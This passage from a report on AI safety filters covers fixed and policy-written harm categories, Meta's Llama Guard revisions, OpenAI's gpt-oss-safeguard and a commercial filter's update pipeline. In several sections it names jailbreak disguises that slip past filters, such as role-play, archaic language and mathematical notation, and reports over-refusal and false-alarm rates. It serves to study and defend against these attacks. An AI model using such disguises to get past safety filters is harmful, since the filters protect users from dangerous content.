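A classifier that uses the catalogue's own descriptions could switch to a new version of the catalogue without relabelled data, much as an open-vocabulary detector accepts new names. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested a simple one that ranks techniques by how closely their official descriptions match the flaw's description. Its top five suggestions included 32% of the techniques the experts had chosen. The classifier trained on expert labels reached 67%, but it needs relabelled data and retraining when the catalogue changes.

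## Chatbot safety filters with categories written as text

Many chatbots run alongside a safety filter, a second, usually much smaller language model that checks users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful requests, but Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that this training is expensive to update and offers no second line of defence once someone gets around it. The filter's categories are kinds of harm, which developers describe in ordinary sentences. Developers can therefore try to change the label schema by rewriting those sentences, much as the operator of an open-vocabulary image detector edits a list of names.

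Given a text, Meta's Llama Guard models write "safe" or "unsafe" and list any categories that an unsafe text violates. The probability of the word "unsafe" serves as a score, usually with a threshold of 0.5. Operators can check requests, answers or both. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* explains that checking requests stops harmful content earliest, while checking only answers gives the chatbot a chance to respond harmlessly to a harmful request. In some of Meta's tests, checking requests prevented more violations but also caused more refusals.

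### From six hazard categories to fourteen

The first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, had six categories. In April 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons published a draft list of 13 hazards, which Meta adopted for later versions. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) says the list took ten weeks to write and would need frequent updates.

| List | Categories | Main change |
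|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 6 | – |
| MLCommons draft | 13 | New list |
| Llama Guard 2 | 11 | The draft without defamation and elections |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | All 13, plus abuse of tools that run code |
| MLCommons AILuminate | 12 | Elections joins "specialized advice" |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Same list, but the filter also accepts pictures |

Meta left defamation and elections out of Llama Guard 2 because judging them requires up-to-date facts. Llama Guard 3 included both, but Meta warned that judging some categories may still require such facts.

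*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a test of chatbots, avoids the problem by having annotators check only whether election advice carries a disclaimer, not whether it is true. If a chatbot gives the correct polling hours without a disclaimer, the answer is safe under Llama Guard 3's definition and a violation under AILuminate's. A wrong date with a disclaimer gets the opposite labels. Because the change looks like a merger of two categories, a developer might just rename the old "elections" labels, but the filter would then be trained on labels that are wrong under the new definition.

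Ghosh and colleagues also let operators switch off two categories, sexual content and specialized advice, because the same answer can be harmless in one product and unacceptable in another. The next version, AILuminate 1.1, kept the 12 categories and added French, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

### What Meta had to retrain

For Llama Guard 2, Meta relabeled the first version's training set under the longer list of categories. It also had a language model write alternative policies that reversed the correct label of an existing example, so that the filter would learn to base its decisions on the policy. On Meta's test for the new list, the old filter had an F1 of 0.665 and the new one 0.915. The old filter wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless answers and the new one 4.0%, so the old filter's low score came from harm it missed. Meta attributes this to the categories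 it had not been trained on.

Llama Guard 3 required new data from people and language models to cover the added categories, seven more languages and tool use. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* reports that, for the abuse of code-running tools, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless examples and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 12.5%. A filter without the right category can therefore block a lot of harmless content as well as miss harmful content.

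Llama Guard 4 kept the same categories but still needed retraining, because Meta built it on a different base model and added support for images. On English text, it caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, for an F1 score of 61%. That was 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's score, which must have been about 53%. Llama Guard 3 had scored 93.9% on Meta's earlier test, but the newer test gives every category equal weight and may contain harder examples, so the drop is little evidence that the model became less effective over time.

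Developers can also give a fixed-list filter new categories without retraining it. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes putting the new categories' names and descriptions into the filter's instructions, with two to four examples of each category if needed. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still lists rewriting the descriptions as a way to customise the filter.

This probably works better for small changes than for a new list. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tested existing filters on unfamiliar categories. Llama Guard 3 correctly sorted 70% of the texts into safe and unsafe, but its F1 averaged over the categories was 3.9%. After training on examples labelled under the new list, it sorted 88% correctly and its average F1 rose to 68.8%. Without retraining, an operator could still have blocked many harmful texts, but could not have relied on the category to choose a response,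 such as showing a helpline number to someone at risk of suicide.

### Filters that read a policy each time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy along with each text and returns a decision and its reasoning. A conventional filter learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, and must be retrained when the policy changes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers can edit the written policy instead. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule against posts about cheating, which general hazard lists don't include.

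OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for the two sizes of the model and for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they are based on:

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
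| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column is low partly because the model receives several policies at once and OpenAI counts an answer only if it is right under all of them. For example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies would score 46% if its mistakes were independent.

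OpenAI says that filters trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still classify better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks. It also says that processing a policy with every text is slow and takes a lot of computation. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power.

To save computing time, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select texts about sensitive subjects, such as biology or self-harm, and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. If the fast classifiers find 95% of the harmful texts and Safety Reasoner catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A text that the fast classifiers miss never reaches Safety Reasoner, however well the policy is written. A rule about a new subject may therefore still require retraining the fast classifiers.

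A written rule also doesn't determine how strictly a model will apply it. *AdaGuard* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model, also called AdaGuard and trained on user-defined policies, with several others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On the AdaptiveSafety test, GPT-5.2 found 93.8% of the violations, but only 69.3% of its alarms were right. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 42% of the acceptable texts. AdaGuard found 82.2% of the violations and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the acceptable texts. On another test, DynaBench, GPT-5.2 was more lenient. It missed a quarter of the violations, but 88.9% of its alarms were right, and its F1 was higher than AdaGuard's. A developer who rewrites a policy therefore still needs labelled examples to check the result, though far fewer than for training.

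Researchers don't yet agree on what a filter with categories written as text should be able to do. *SafePyramid* (2026) calls the approach under-defined because existing filters handle policies differently and produce different outputs. The paper's test requires a filter to name every rule a text violates, including rules that depend on one another and rules that use unfamiliar concepts.

### A new harm and an old harm in disguise

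Ming and colleagues distinguish two ways a request can get past a filter. In the first, the request is worded ordinarily but involves a harm that no category covers. For example, a bank might discover that its chatbot helps customers gamble. In the second, called a jailbreak, someone asks for something the filter already prohibits but phrases it in an unfamiliar way.

Rewriting the policy can add a missing category within minutes. It helps less when a prohibited request is disguised, because the policy already covers the request and the model has failed to recognise it. Describing the disguise in the policy may help a model that needs only a hint to recognise the request, but it won't help a model that can't interpret the request at all, for instance because it is in a language the model handles poorly.

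*SafePro* (2026) measured the benefit of a policy that fits the task by testing filters on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work, which general hazard lists cover poorly. Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9% of the instructions. With a policy written to match the test's criteria, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 50.5%, so it still missed about half even though the policy described what to look for.

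Evidence on unfamiliar forms is less direct. *UniGuard* (2026) added written policies to the training of a small filter (0.6 billion parameters). The filter's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test with policies from the same source, but barely changed on two other tests. *UniGuard* concludes that policies alone are not enough for recognising harm across different formats. However, those formats were not meant to disguise harm, and a large reasoning model might do better than such a small filter.

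### Learning a tactic from one example

Retraining can teach a filter to recognise a jailbreak tactic if the defender has enough examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few are needed. They took six known tactics and supplied the defence with a few successful attempts using each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per tactic, aimed at many harmful goals.

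The researchers tried five ways to use these examples: generating text-matching rules, retraining the filter, training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the requests, showing the filter similar examples as it worked, and adding a protective instruction to each user's request. Retraining worked best. With one real example of each tactic, it cut the success rate of further attempts more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Text-matching rules also did well on the original tactics but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

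Across both kinds of attempt, 12% succeeded when Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the real examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

The researchers had prepared the variants in advance, so the test did not include attackers adapting to the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the updates work might design tactics around them. Their approach also depends on someone being able to identify successful attempts afterwards and on the first few doing limited damage, so even a quick repair would come too late if a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

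### Six updates to a filter in use

Ming and colleagues describe a system that has updated a commercial filter since April 2026. The filter belongs to Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company where some of the researchers work, and has 1.7 billion parameters. An update takes five steps:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat and collects at least 30 examples, with a description.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.
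3. Another program checks the labels against instructions it derives from the description. It then keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
4. The system trains a new filter from the base model on everything it has kept from this and earlier updates.
5. It releases the filter if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points. Otherwise it trains further or writes new examples, and after two failures a person takes over.

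The label check combines the two designs. A large model applies a written policy to a few thousand training examples, and a small filter learns from the results. The company pays for the large model to read the policy once per training example instead of once per user request.

The table shows F1 scores for six threats found in customers' traffic between April and June 2026. AdaptiveGuard is an earlier filter that updates itself by learning from unusual-looking requests.

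| New threat | Just before its update | Just after | Best filter without updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise: archaic language | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Harm: misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Harm: physically dangerous misinformation | 70.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Harm: help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Disguise: role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
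| Disguise: mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

AdaptiveGuard did well on disguises but never adapted to either kind of misinformation, because the requests looked ordinary and didn't set off its alarm. Sangfor's system instead measures how far a request's meaning lies from the training data:

novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

Cosine similarity is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The system sets aside requests that score above the 99th percentile of the training data and alerts the security team when at least 30 of them form a cluster. Requiring a cluster keeps the number of reviews manageable, but a harm that only a few users ask about may never trigger an alert.

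Each update mostly improved detection of the threat it targeted. F1 on mathematical notation rose only from 58.0 to 68.7 as the system learned the other five threats, then reached 97.0 after the update for mathematical notation. The updates also carried over to versions of the same disguises from published research, which the system had not trained on. The final filter scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on these.

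An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It took 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. These figures leave out the time before anyone notices the new tactic, which adds to the total delay, as it did with the striped trucks. The system handled 14 of the 15 threats that arose in the first two months. The exception was an attack in a language in which the models that write the training examples are weak.

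Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each update partly to prevent poisoning.

### Harmless requests after an update

A filter can learn to block a disguise by blocking everything written in that style. Peng and colleagues checked for this by measuring refusals on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot requests, after removing inappropriate ones. All five methods raised the refusal rate. Retraining raised it only slightly, but the researchers had set the filter's threshold to keep refusals at the original level and had included harmless WildChat requests in the training data. They acknowledge that including those requests is probably part of the reason the increase was small. Users whose requests differ from those in WildChat might see more refusals.

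In Sangfor's case, two of the updates greatly reduced false alarms:

| Threat | Harmful requests found, original filter | After the update | Harmless requests flagged, original filter | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original filter caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests, but only because it blocked most role-play. After the update, it could recognise harmless role-play requests.

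The choice of harmless training examples probably explains much of this. To counter a disguise, the system rewrites ordinary harmless requests in the same style. For a new harm, it writes harmless requests on the same subject, such as advice against gambling, so the filter can't rely on the topic alone. The proportion of difficult examples also matters. When Ming and colleagues trained only on examples the old filter found difficult, the new filter flagged 8.8% of harmless requests in the gambling test instead of 1.5%, and it found less of the harm.

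The researchers measured these rates on requests close to the new threats and give no refusal rate for everyday traffic. Their broader tests are reassuring but don't measure that rate directly. F1 on XSTest, which checks for excessive caution, rose from 79.7 to 82.7 over the six updates. F1 on OpenAI's moderation set fell from 77.8 to 73.8 after the gambling update, then recovered most of the loss.

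Nearly all everyday traffic is harmless, so a filter's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones even when its false-alarm rate is low. In Meta's test, Llama Guard 3 found 93.1% of harmful English answers and wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless ones. At these rates, if one answer in 100 were harmful, a million answers would produce about 9,300 correct alarms and 39,600 false ones. An update that raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point would block another 9,900 harmless answers.

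### Old filters on newer requests

Ming and colleagues also ran filters that nobody had updated on the 2026 threats. The table averages F1 over the six threats and over six established public tests:

| Filter | Public tests | New threats | New threats without territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.2 | 46.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 85.6 | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.4 | 72.9 | 85.4 |
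| Sangfor, before the updates | 85.3 | 58.3 | 65.6 |
| Sangfor, after six updates | 86.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 |

Sangfor's original and final filters scored almost the same on the public tests, although the original missed or misjudged much of the new traffic. An operator who watched only those scores would have seen little reason to update the filter.

The drop from the first column to the second overstates how quickly filters go out of date. Ming and colleagues chose the new threats because they had got past Sangfor's filter and were also difficult for other filters. Llama Guard 3 also handles mixed Chinese and English traffic poorly, regardless of its age. Whether a claim about disputed territory is misinformation depends on whose rules apply, so a filter that lets it through may be correctly following a different policy. With that category excluded, YuFeng-XGuard scored only 3 points lower on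 the new threats than on the public tests.

A fairer test would be to run one unchanged filter on a random sample of each month's requests, all labelled under the same policy. Malware researchers do this with each month's apps.
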